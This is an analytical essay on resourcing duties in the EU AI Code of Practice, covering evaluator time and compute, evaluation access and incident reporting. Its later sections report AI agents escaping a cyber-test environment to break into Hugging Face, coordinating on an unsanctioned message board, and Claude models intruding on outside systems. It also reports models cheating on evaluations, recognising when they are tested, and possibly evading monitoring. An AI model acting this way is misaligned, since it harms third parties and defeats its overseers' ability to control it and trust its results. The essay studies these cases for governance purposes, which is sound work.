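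The process reading rests mainly on the verb "oversee". Elsewhere the drafters stated the outcome directly. Evaluation teams "will be provided with" adequate compute and staffing, and under Commitment 9 signatories commit to "providing resourcing" for incident reporting. The different wording here suggests a different duty. The process reading is also easier to comply with, because a board can know whether it has studied a budget carefully but cannot know in advance whether the AI Office will consider thirty people enough.

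The result reading starts from Commitment 8, which commits signatories to "allocating appropriate resources" and does not mention oversight. The heading of Measure 8.2 uses nearly the same words. In the body of the measure, "appropriate" describes the resources, not the quality of the board's discussion. Recital (i) adds that signatories should interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Even a well-documented board discussion does little for that objective if the monitoring team still lacks the processors it needs.

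Most commentators describe a result, namely that adequate resources are available. CSET writes that governance structures "ensure appropriate resources are available", and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* refers to ensuring adequate resources. METR's template keeps the management's role and adds that resources should be proportionate to the level of risk. I would not give these descriptions much weight, because each is a line in a longer summary and none of the writers was choosing between the two readings.

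The process and result readings lead to different conclusions in two cases at Northmoor. In the first, the Chief Risk Officer asks for twenty analysts and explains why. The board discusses the request for an hour and approves five, without deciding which work to drop. Six months later, the team has 3,000 flagged conversations that nobody has read. Northmoor has probably complied under the process reading, but not under the result reading. In the second case, the executives give the Chief Risk Officer everything the work needs, but the board never considers the matter, so the result is adequate but the process is missing.

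The text fits best with a duty that requires both appropriate resources and oversight. The unread conversations are a problem because the resources were not appropriate, however long the meeting lasted. A board that never looked is also a problem, since it did not oversee anything.

This leaves open how strictly to judge a company's allocation of resources. Judging it by later outcomes would be unfair, since a well-resourced company can still have a serious incident and a careless one can avoid one by luck. A more reasonable test is whether the allocation suited the risks that the company knew about, or should have known about, when it made the decision, and whether the company corrected the allocation as the evidence changed. The Code does not state this test explicitly, but it requires signatories to assess risks continuously, which would make little sense if their resources stayed fixed.

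Unlike Measure 8.1, Measure 8.2 has no presumption of fulfilment. Northmoor therefore cannot establish compliance just by pointing to a committee, a ratio or a certificate, and the AI Office has no checklist for proving a breach. This slightly favours the result reading, because if board minutes were enough, the drafters could have said so, as they did for the organisation chart. But they may have found no set of facts that would show adequate resources in every company.

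Under either reading, the board's papers will matter. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation so they can show the AI Office that they follow the Code. The glossary counts the measures under Commitment 8 as "governance mitigations", one of three kinds of systemic-risk mitigation. A decision on the risk team's budget is therefore plausibly a key decision.

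It is less clear whether the Framework must also cover resources. The Framework must describe the signatory's mitigation processes and measures at a high level, which METR takes to mean the safety and security mitigations in Commitments 5 and 6. The glossary's definition is wider and would include Measure 8.2. A cautious signatory would include at least a paragraph on how it allocates resources to its risk functions.

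### Independence and incentives under Measure 8.3

Resources are of limited use if staff are afraid to use them, so Measure 8.3 is also relevant here. Under it, signatories take appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. The measure's examples of indicators include incentives and "sufficient independence" for staff who assess and mitigate risk, anonymous surveys, reporting channels that people actually use, and no retaliation against anyone who reports a risk to the authorities. Because these are only examples, a signatory does not have to show all of them.

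The indicator on independence covers more people than the separation rule in Measure 8.1, which concerns only the executive in charge of support and monitoring. Northmoor's Chief Risk Officer may be separate from research while the analysts still work in the research department, which sets their pay and decides their promotions. If the analysts' bonuses depend on releasing the model by a certain date, they lose money whenever they find a reason to delay it.

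Control over resources can have the same effect. If the Head of Research can take back the risk team's processors during a busy training run, the team has compute only when Research does not need it. Northmoor could deal with this by reserving compute that only the Chief Risk Officer or the board can release to other teams. The Code does not require this arrangement, but it would serve both Measures 8.2 and 8.3.

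Surveys and reporting channels can also reveal shortages that a budget does not. Staff who are comfortable raising concerns about a model can report, for example, that they had three days for a test that needed three weeks. Someone then needs time to follow up on the report. METR's template goes further than the Code on follow-up, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and a quarterly summary for directors, both based on Californian law.

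### Lighter terms for smaller companies

The Code has simpler rules for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps. Under the EU's usual definitions, SMEs have fewer than 250 employees and small mid-caps fewer than 750, and both must also stay within financial ceilings. Northmoor is too large for either group, but a developer with 150 employees would qualify.

Under Measure 8.1, a small company can assign oversight mainly to one member of the supervisory body instead of a committee. The supervisory body can also periodically assess the company's risk processes itself, for example by approving the Framework assessment, instead of relying on a Head of Internal Audit. The company still needs at least one executive responsible for support and monitoring, but the Code does not repeat for small companies that this person must stay out of research and product development. Since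 the general rule already requires at least one executive, the separate sentence for small companies would add nothing if that ban still applied to them. The technical director of a small company can therefore probably handle support and monitoring alongside research and product development without the company losing the presumption.

Measure 8.2 has no simplified version for smaller companies. Recital (h) states that simplified ways of complying should be possible for them "as proportionate", but the example it gives is reporting. A small company may have fewer posts and shorter documents, and its Model Report may contain less detail where its size and capacity make this necessary. It must still provide the resources that the risks require, in line with Article 55, which makes no allowance for a provider's size.

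Smaller signatories may contact the AI Office about external evaluation and monitoring after release, and the office "may provide support or resources" but has no obligation to do so. Under recital (e), signatories also recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, so two small developers might share one testing platform and each spend less than they would alone.

Hugging Face was sceptical about this in its comment on the first draft. It argued that where scientists do not agree on how to assess a risk, small and medium-sized developers will find it hard to rely on open or collaborative solutions, while larger ones can more easily dedicate resources to compliance. The drafts have changed since then, but the difficulty remains for any risk that lacks a good shared test.

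The drafters did not expect many small companies to be affected. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the compute threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission adjusts the threshold or otherwise narrows the duties, Measure 8.2 could apply to many companies that the drafters did not have in mind.

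### Arguments for and against the open standard

Few commentators have written about Measure 8.2 in detail, but the wider debate about the Code's open wording applies to it. The policy case against a fixed headcount is that good tools can do the work of many people. In recital (f) of the Code, which supports this case, signatories recognise that alternative means deserve consideration if they achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

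Critics of open wording complain that companies do not know how to apply it. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) finds that the Code gives "insufficient operational guidance" for turning its high-level requirements into effective risk management. Küsters (2025), in *Next Steps in Addressing Systemic AI Risk*, had already criticised ambiguous language in the second draft. That draft still contained performance indicators, so indicators alone evidently do not make a text clear.

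A further objection is that open-ended standards usually become clearer as companies, auditors and courts see what others do. CSET says the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice, but criticises how little signatories have to publish. If nobody outside the AI Office can see what resources risk teams receive, a shared sense of what is appropriate will develop slowly.

The Code has good reason to leave the amount of resources open, since any figure would be wrong for most companies, but its lack of a method for deciding the amount is harder to defend. It could have required the board to record what each risk function asked for, what it received, and the reasons for any difference, which would work for a company of any size. The AI Office could still recommend this, because recital (i) has signatories interpret the chapter together with the office's guidance on the Act, and the chairs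 and vice-chairs asked for ongoing guidance in a statement. In the same statement, they did name headcounts for the regulator, recommending 100 staff for its AI safety unit and 200 for everyone who implements the Act.

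## Time, staff and computing power for model evaluations

Measure 8.2 lets each signatory decide what resources are appropriate, but the Code is much more specific about the teams that test the model. Appendix 3.4 covers their qualifications, access, information, time, computing power, staffing and engineering support. For time, it gives a figure of 20 business days.

Appendix 3 applies to the evaluations in a full risk assessment. Signatories carry out this assessment at least before a model reaches the market, again when something undermines their reasons for accepting the risks, and normally every six months for their most capable models. In between, they run lighter tests, such as automated benchmarks at set points in training. These tests need not meet the appendix's standards, including the requirement to give evaluators 20 days.

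### What an evaluation team must have

The evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The European Commission's text of the Code gives three indicative qualifications: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk; having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is too new for that. Any one of these is enough, so a security engineer can qualify without a degree. The requirement applies to the team as a whole, so a biologist who cannot program and an engineer who knows no biology can qualify together. Either of them alone might misread the results. For example, the engineer could score a model's answers about a pathogen against a key without noticing that an answer marked wrong would work in a laboratory.

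Evaluators need adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients and logits, which are numerical traces of what happens inside the model, and the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. It also includes the version with the fewest safety mitigations. If evaluators test only the public version, it may refuse a dangerous request, and the refusal will look like a lack of ability. An attacker who gets around the safeguards could still use that ability.

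Chains of thought help evaluators find out how a model got its score. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. It also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

The **information** evaluators need includes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), relevant training data, test sets and earlier results. Some of it is available only from the developer. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI assured it that nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities and that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true. If OpenAI had not shared such a technique, METR would have measured weaker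 performance than OpenAI could get from the model.

Compute budgets must allow for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeated runs. Repetition matters because models do not succeed every time. If a model can complete a dangerous task in 30% of attempts, a single run will miss this ability 70% of the time, and six runs will all miss it about 12% of the time. If the success rate is only 5%, six runs will all miss it 74% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to bring that figure below 5%, though an attacker can make many more attempts than that.

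Longer runs also help, but with diminishing returns. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, the highest budget it had used until then, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. A signatory could reasonably use such a finding to argue that a smaller budget is adequate, but it would need to have run the longer test at least once to know this.

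**Engineering support and staffing.** Evaluators need engineers to deal with faulty tests. METR found seven problematic tasks in its suite, for instance because they assumed tools the model did not have. Removing them raised its estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time.

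The choice of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, made a larger difference. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, METR's preliminary estimate was below one hour. The comparison is rough because the two scaffolds did not run on exactly the same tasks. But a team without time to try a second scaffold could have reported less than half of what the model could do.

Staffing only has to be "adequate", with no minimum team size. People remain necessary even when machines do most of the checking. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. The model had, for example, extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it treated these attempts:

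| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours |
| discard them | 71 hours |
| count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Even the first has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. A team without enough reviewers would probably have missed some of the cheating and published one of these numbers with too much confidence.

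Appendix 3.2 helps to show how much of each resource is enough, because it requires Signatories to get at least as much capability out of the model as the misuse actors in their risk scenarios could. If a scenario involves a well-funded criminal group, a test with one engineer and a small token budget is too little. For its security rules, the Code describes one type of attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. If "several months" means 60 working days, that attacker has 600 person-days, while three evaluators with 20 days each have 60. Evaluators have advantages that make up for part of this gap, such as direct access to a version without safeguards. Still, the 20 days measure only elapsed time, and the amount of work also depends on the number of evaluators.

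### Outside evaluators, before and after release

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model before release. Under Appendix 3.4, they must give these evaluators the same kinds of resources as internal teams, including adequate access, information and time. If an independent evaluator assures the signatory that its staffing is adequate, the signatory may rely on this. That makes sense, since a developer such as OpenAI cannot decide how many people an evaluator such as METR hires. The Code does not extend this reliance to time or compute, which the signatory controls.

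There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and there must be no other known difference that would materially increase it. The signatory assesses this separately for each systemic risk, so a model might need outside testing for cyber offence but not for biological weapons.

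Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how hard this exception can be to apply. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has weaker cyber capabilities than its earlier model Claude Mythos 5, mainly because it is much worse at exploiting software vulnerabilities. On automated chemical and biological tests, Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be stronger in that field, based on other evidence. If Mythos 5 were the reference model, the exception would fit the cyber results fairly easily, but Anthropic would have to argue that the chemical and biological gains were minor.

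The second exception applies when a signatory cannot find qualified outside evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and justify the lack of outside evaluators in the Model Report.

This exception could matter in practice because evaluators have limited capacity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement, and METR says it cannot promise to cover every notable release. It may have left these models out for other reasons. But even a signatory that offers generous access and compute may find no qualified evaluator available.

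Evaluators must also be independent, which the glossary defines as not depending financially on the signatory and reaching conclusions free from its control. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. The tokens used in a test cannot count as financial dependence, because Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to provide such resources and no evaluator would otherwise qualify. But METR also uses the tokens for research and engineering, and an organisation that came to rely on them for its other work would have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

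METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block publication of conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not lead it to change any conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR could still qualify under the Code's definition, which concerns an evaluator's freedom to reach conclusions, not its control over publication. Measure 7.4 separately provides for evaluators to keep control over the publication of their findings, subject to existing confidentiality obligations, so an agreement like OpenAI's could still limit what the public learns.

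After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. The exception for similarly safe models also applies. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They may not train on the test data without the evaluators' express permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They may normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days after learning of them.

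Measure 3.5 provides for access but not for the other resources in Appendix 3.4. It mentions no engineering support, staffing or minimum period, so an evaluator needs its own money and engineers. The access must still be "adequate", and a free account with the usual usage limits would hardly be enough for a test like METR's, which takes about 1,000 runs.

### What the AI Office receives in the Model Report

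Measure 7.3(1)(g) requires signatories to describe in the Model Report the "access and other resources" they gave to internal teams and outside evaluators. A signatory may instead arrange for the outside evaluators to send their information directly to the AI Office when it submits the Model Report. The AI Office therefore receives an account of testing resources for every new systemic-risk model from a signatory without having to request it. The Code has no equivalent reporting requirement for the wider resources under Measure 8.2.

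The measure does not specify how detailed the description must be. A useful entry by Northmoor, the invented company from the previous section, might state that four outside cyber evaluators had access to the release candidate and to a version without safeguards from 2 to 27 March 2026 (20 business days), with a budget of 10 billion tokens and one Northmoor engineer on call. It would also state that the version without safeguards was unavailable for three of those days. The AI Office could compare such an entry with those of other signatories, and with the evaluators' own report where there is one. It would learn almost nothing from an entry stating only that the evaluators had "adequate access and compute".

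The description can also arrive late. The AI Office normally gets the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, but a signatory acting in good faith may delay it by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report. That report needs to contain only the signatory's reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the risk landscape. If outside evaluators had only four days with the model, the AI Office might not learn this until three weeks after the public began using it.

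The public may never learn what resources evaluators had. Where signatories have to publish a summary of the Model Report, it must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and mitigations, but it need not describe the evaluators' resources. Information about actual practice comes from documents that developers and evaluators chose to publish.

### What evaluators had in 2025 and 2026

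METR's reports contain some of the most detailed public information about an evaluator's working conditions:

| What METR examined | Time | What METR received or used |
|---|---|---|
| any model, with its standard software tasks | typically at least one to two weeks | six runs per task, about 1,000 runs in total |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | included work on an earlier checkpoint (a saved version from training) | reasoning traces, OpenAI's assurances, up to 32 million tokens per attempt |
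| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | no number of days in METR's report | the final version and a "railfree" one, raw chains of thought, a guide to OpenAI's scaffold |
| internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | assessment window from 16 February to 16 March 2026 | the most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, non-public information on capabilities, use and monitoring |
| Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6 | nine days from receiving the revised report to publishing the reviews | the unredacted report and other material |

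The first row is the best evidence of how long a test takes. METR explains that the runs should in theory take about a day. The rest of the time goes into setting up access, trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, choosing a scaffold, restarting failed runs, and having several people review suspicious results. With a non-public model, METR also has to debug unfamiliar behaviour in the interface. A company that provides unlimited compute but only three days would therefore not get a proper result.

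The table does not list total compute, but the maximum would be 32 billion tokens, if all 1,000 runs used the full 32 million each. The actual figure would be far lower because many of the tasks are short.

The window in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) contains 21 weekdays, close to the Code's number, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. METR was assessing four companies in the same month, and the window is the period its conclusions describe, which may differ from the time it had access to each model. METR designed the exercise to assess companies periodically and did not tie it to any release, so it can supplement but not replace the tests that the Code requires before a model reaches the market.

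The last row is a different kind of work, a review of Anthropic's own risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another Anthropic report. Such reviews use little compute but a lot of expert time, including that of the Anthropic staff who answer questions.

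METR's published terms show a clearer improvement in access and independence than in evaluation time. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its posts on the evaluations of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the exercise with four companies, none had a right to approve the industry-wide report, but each could redact non-public information about itself or withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced some of its decisions.

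Other evaluators have also tested recent models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes cyber and alignment testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers the institute's tests of cyber safeguards and external red-teaming campaigns, in which outsiders try to break a model's defences. Anthropic notes that it ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself. This does not conflict with the Code, since external tests supplement internal ones, but it makes the Model Report's description of internal testing at least as important as its description of external testing. The Model Reports are separate from these public cards and may contain more about resources.

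More time and compute cannot fix every test. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, could not produce meaningful results for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was too aware of being tested. This account is second-hand, but the problem is general. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, repeating the test only measures the wrong behaviour more precisely. Evaluators then need more realistic tests, or access to the model's activations to study what it is doing internally. Appendix 3.4 provides for that access "as appropriate", and it would be hard to argue that access is inappropriate in a case like this.

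METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported undesirable behaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol in internal use. If later models showed much less of it, they might have become better behaved or might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR considers it impossible to tell which in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems. Appendix 3.4 mostly covers access to the model, so a signatory could follow it closely without resolving that question.

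### Is 20 business days a minimum?

Appendix 3.4 requires that evaluators get enough time to competently design or adapt, debug, run and analyse their tests, as appropriate for the risk, the method and the method's novelty. It gives an example in which "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and methods.

The words "at least" suggest a minimum, but they are part of the example, and a fixed minimum would not fit a rule that depends on the method. METR's standard test typically takes one to two weeks or a little more. If an evaluator reran an established test in nine business days and had time to check the results properly, it would be odd to find a breach because eleven days went unused.

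A signatory can give its evaluators 20 days and still not meet the requirement. The example covers only "most" risks and methods, and the drafters included no presumption of fulfilment like the one in Measure 8.1. Suppose Northmoor gives its evaluators 20 days, but the interface does not work until day 8 and the version without safeguards arrives on day 15. The evaluators then have only a few days for the most important part of the test.

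The 20-day figure works best as a default. A signatory that provides 20 days of working access for an ordinary evaluation should have little to explain, but one that provides less should be ready to show why that was enough. The evaluators' opinion would be good evidence. The decision to shorten a test also seems to be one of the key decisions that signatories track under Measure 10.1.

The Code is less clear about what the 20 days apply to. Since the appropriate time depends on the risk and the method, the natural reading is that each evaluation gets its own 20 days. Four evaluations would then take 20 days if separate teams run them in parallel and 80 if one team runs them in turn. The Code also does not specify whether evaluators must have the final version of the model for the whole period. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots during training and bases its final decision on both the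 release candidate and the trend leading up to it. This is a sensible way to save time, and it fits the rule that signatories need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. It becomes risky if the last weeks of training change the model considerably. Evaluators would then need enough time with the final version to check whether their earlier results still hold.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July 2026, and METR's list dates its evaluation of the successor, Claude Opus 5.5, to 22 September, 42 weekdays later. A 20-day evaluation would take almost half of that time, and a public call for evaluators followed by the evaluation would take 40 of the 42 days. A company on this schedule cannot recruit outside evaluators from scratch for each model, so it needs standing arrangements with them.

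Some companies will find 20 days too slow when a competitor may release a model in the meantime. The Code lets them save time by running tests in parallel, starting on earlier checkpoints, and using the exception for similarly safe models. According to Anthropic's card, the company may similarly omit laborious studies for some models that do not push the frontier of capabilities. These studies include uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. None of these methods exempts a company from a full evaluation when a model is clearly more capable than its predecessors, and competition matters most for those releases.

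Good tests can take longer to build than to run. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so another two weeks with the same tasks would not produce a reliable figure for a model beyond that point. METR needs longer tasks, and it usually pays skilled people to attempt each one to find out how long a human takes. Each attempt at a 16-hour task takes two working days. Twenty business days may be enough to run a new test of this kind but is unlikely to be enough to develop it. Signatories therefore need to pay for some evaluation staff, computing power and test development between releases.

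## Resources for handling incidents, and the events of summer 2026

Under Commitment 9 of the Code, signatories commit to tracking, documenting and reporting relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay. They also commit to "providing resourcing" for this work that is appropriate to the incident's severity and "the degree of involvement of their model". Measure 8.2, by contrast, ties resources to the risks a model poses.

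Recital (j) rules out waiting for an incident before paying for anything. It explains that a company cannot track incidents only in retrospect, because the relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time the company becomes aware of one. A signatory therefore needs people and systems that keep records all the time, and a way to assign more people to an incident once it knows how severe the incident is. It can spend less if its model played only a small part, for example if a criminal used the model to translate a few emails.

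### The work that Commitment 9 involves

Signatories must look for incidents outside the company as well as inside it. They review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and downstream companies how to report problems. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident, or suspects so with reasonable likelihood, it has a fixed time to send the AI Office an initial report, save in exceptional circumstances:

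| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| a death | 10 days |
| serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any recommendations to the authorities. A root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring can follow later. If the signatory does not yet have some of this information, it must record that in the report.

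Suppose Northmoor, the invented company from earlier sections, learns on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model took part in a cyberattack. Its initial report is due on Saturday 6 March, because the Code counts calendar days here. Northmoor must then send an update at least every four weeks, so by 3 April, 1 May and 29 May. If it resolves the incident on 10 June, the final report is due by 9 August. An incident is resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks. Northmoor would send five reports in about five months, and it must keep the records for at least five years.

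The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from the day of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring learns of incidents later and can report them later. This makes the resource clause more important, because it also covers the tracking that determines when a company finds out.

### The security team

Under the Code's security rules, Appendix 4.5(7) separately requires Signatories to use a security team to monitor alerts from software that detects suspicious activity on their devices, and to handle security breaches "in a timely and effective manner". The appendix does not specify the team's size or hours. Covering one post around the clock would take 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. An on-call rota costs less, but the people on it still need enough knowledge and authority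 to act at night.

Security teams mostly look for intruders. The Code's definition of insider threats also includes AI models, but a model that attacks someone else's systems from inside the company falls partly outside these teams' usual work. OpenAI had an incident of this kind in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes how AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. An internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran code on 41 production servers, accessed credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

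OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble long before:

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| around 26 May | an agent was using an unsanctioned message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | an alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to a cyber evaluation | on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
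| 5 July | after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and fixed several weaknesses; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | a new alert, which OpenAI then connected to the breach that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and informed Hugging Face |

The monitoring tools raised alerts in June and July, and people responded to them. But the responders did not understand what they were looking at, and perhaps lacked the confidence or authority to stop a test. Under Measure 8.2, this looks more like a lack of "information and knowledge" than a lack of money or tools. There may also have been too few responders, or they may have been too busy, but this cannot be determined from the sequence of events.

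OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it attributes the models' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Critics put more weight on the missed signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several of them and failed to act. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, found significant gaps in monitoring and governance. I find the critics more convincing about the weeks before the breach. The confluence may explain the agents' behaviour, but it does not explain why a team saw forbidden internet access in May and the people in charge of incident response still did not understand its importance in July.

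### What a root cause analysis takes

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

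The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices over six days and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out that their data was incomplete.

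This work did not cover earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation process or its planned fixes. OpenAI also had its own teams working on the incident and hired the security firm CrowdStrike. A signatory that budgets for one analyst and a week of work will therefore have too little for a large incident involving many agents, though that could be more than enough for a small incident with a single transcript.

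The investigation's independence is also disputed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the investigators examined only events from 7 to 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, has after a crash.

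Commitment 9 requires a root cause analysis but not an independent one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR urges companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation.

### The intrusions by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The earliest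 incidents dated from April.

Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. At five minutes per run, one person would need about 11,750 hours, or more than six years of full-time work, so the review must have relied heavily on software. Anthropic evidently had the means to find the incidents quickly once it looked, but by then some of the evidence had been in its records for up to three months. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything either.

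Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring and a more thorough review of the logs would have helped. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the prompt had told the models they had no internet access. In its later post, it gives more weight to the models' behaviour and names recklessness as one of two alignment failures.

### What the companies changed

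The best-known staffing change came before the incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also moved to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. The engineers' transfer was part of an effort that began in early April, although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as a new step. The transfer was temporary, and each team could return to its earlier work once it met strict criteria. Most had done so by early summer.

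Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and it moved people before anyone forced it to, so the transfer is not an admission about the July disclosures. Moving them when it saw the risk rise is close to what Measure 8.2 requires. But Anthropic acknowledges that "what this work missed was evaluations". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

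Anthropic comes closest to admitting a shortage in its account of training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to decide on every one the software flagged. The company froze changes for about a month in April, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects the remaining flaws may have contributed to the incidents, but it has not shown this.

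After July, both companies mainly changed their tools and procedures:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | extends the monitoring of models' reasoning, with the goal of covering all work in which a model can use tools | software that blocks suspected escapes from a test in real time and alerts a person |
| Response | the most severe alerts page staff at any hour; if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity | ends the test automatically when the software detects an escape attempt |
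| Work stopped | all training and use of the internal research model | external cyber evaluations, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
| Organisation | clearer rules on who must respond and who may stop an activity | new rules for outside companies that test models with reduced safeguards |

OpenAI's plan includes no figures for staff or spending, but the changes will need both, because staff must answer pages at night and monitoring the reasoning of so many agents takes computing power. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. If so, a fairly ordinary investment could have prevented the incident. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this claim, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess the planned fixes.

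The new 30-minute rule addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when responders needed a reason to stop the test. Under the rule, they would need a reason to let it continue. The change adds little to salary costs but can interrupt a lot of research, so it only works if management accepts the interruptions.

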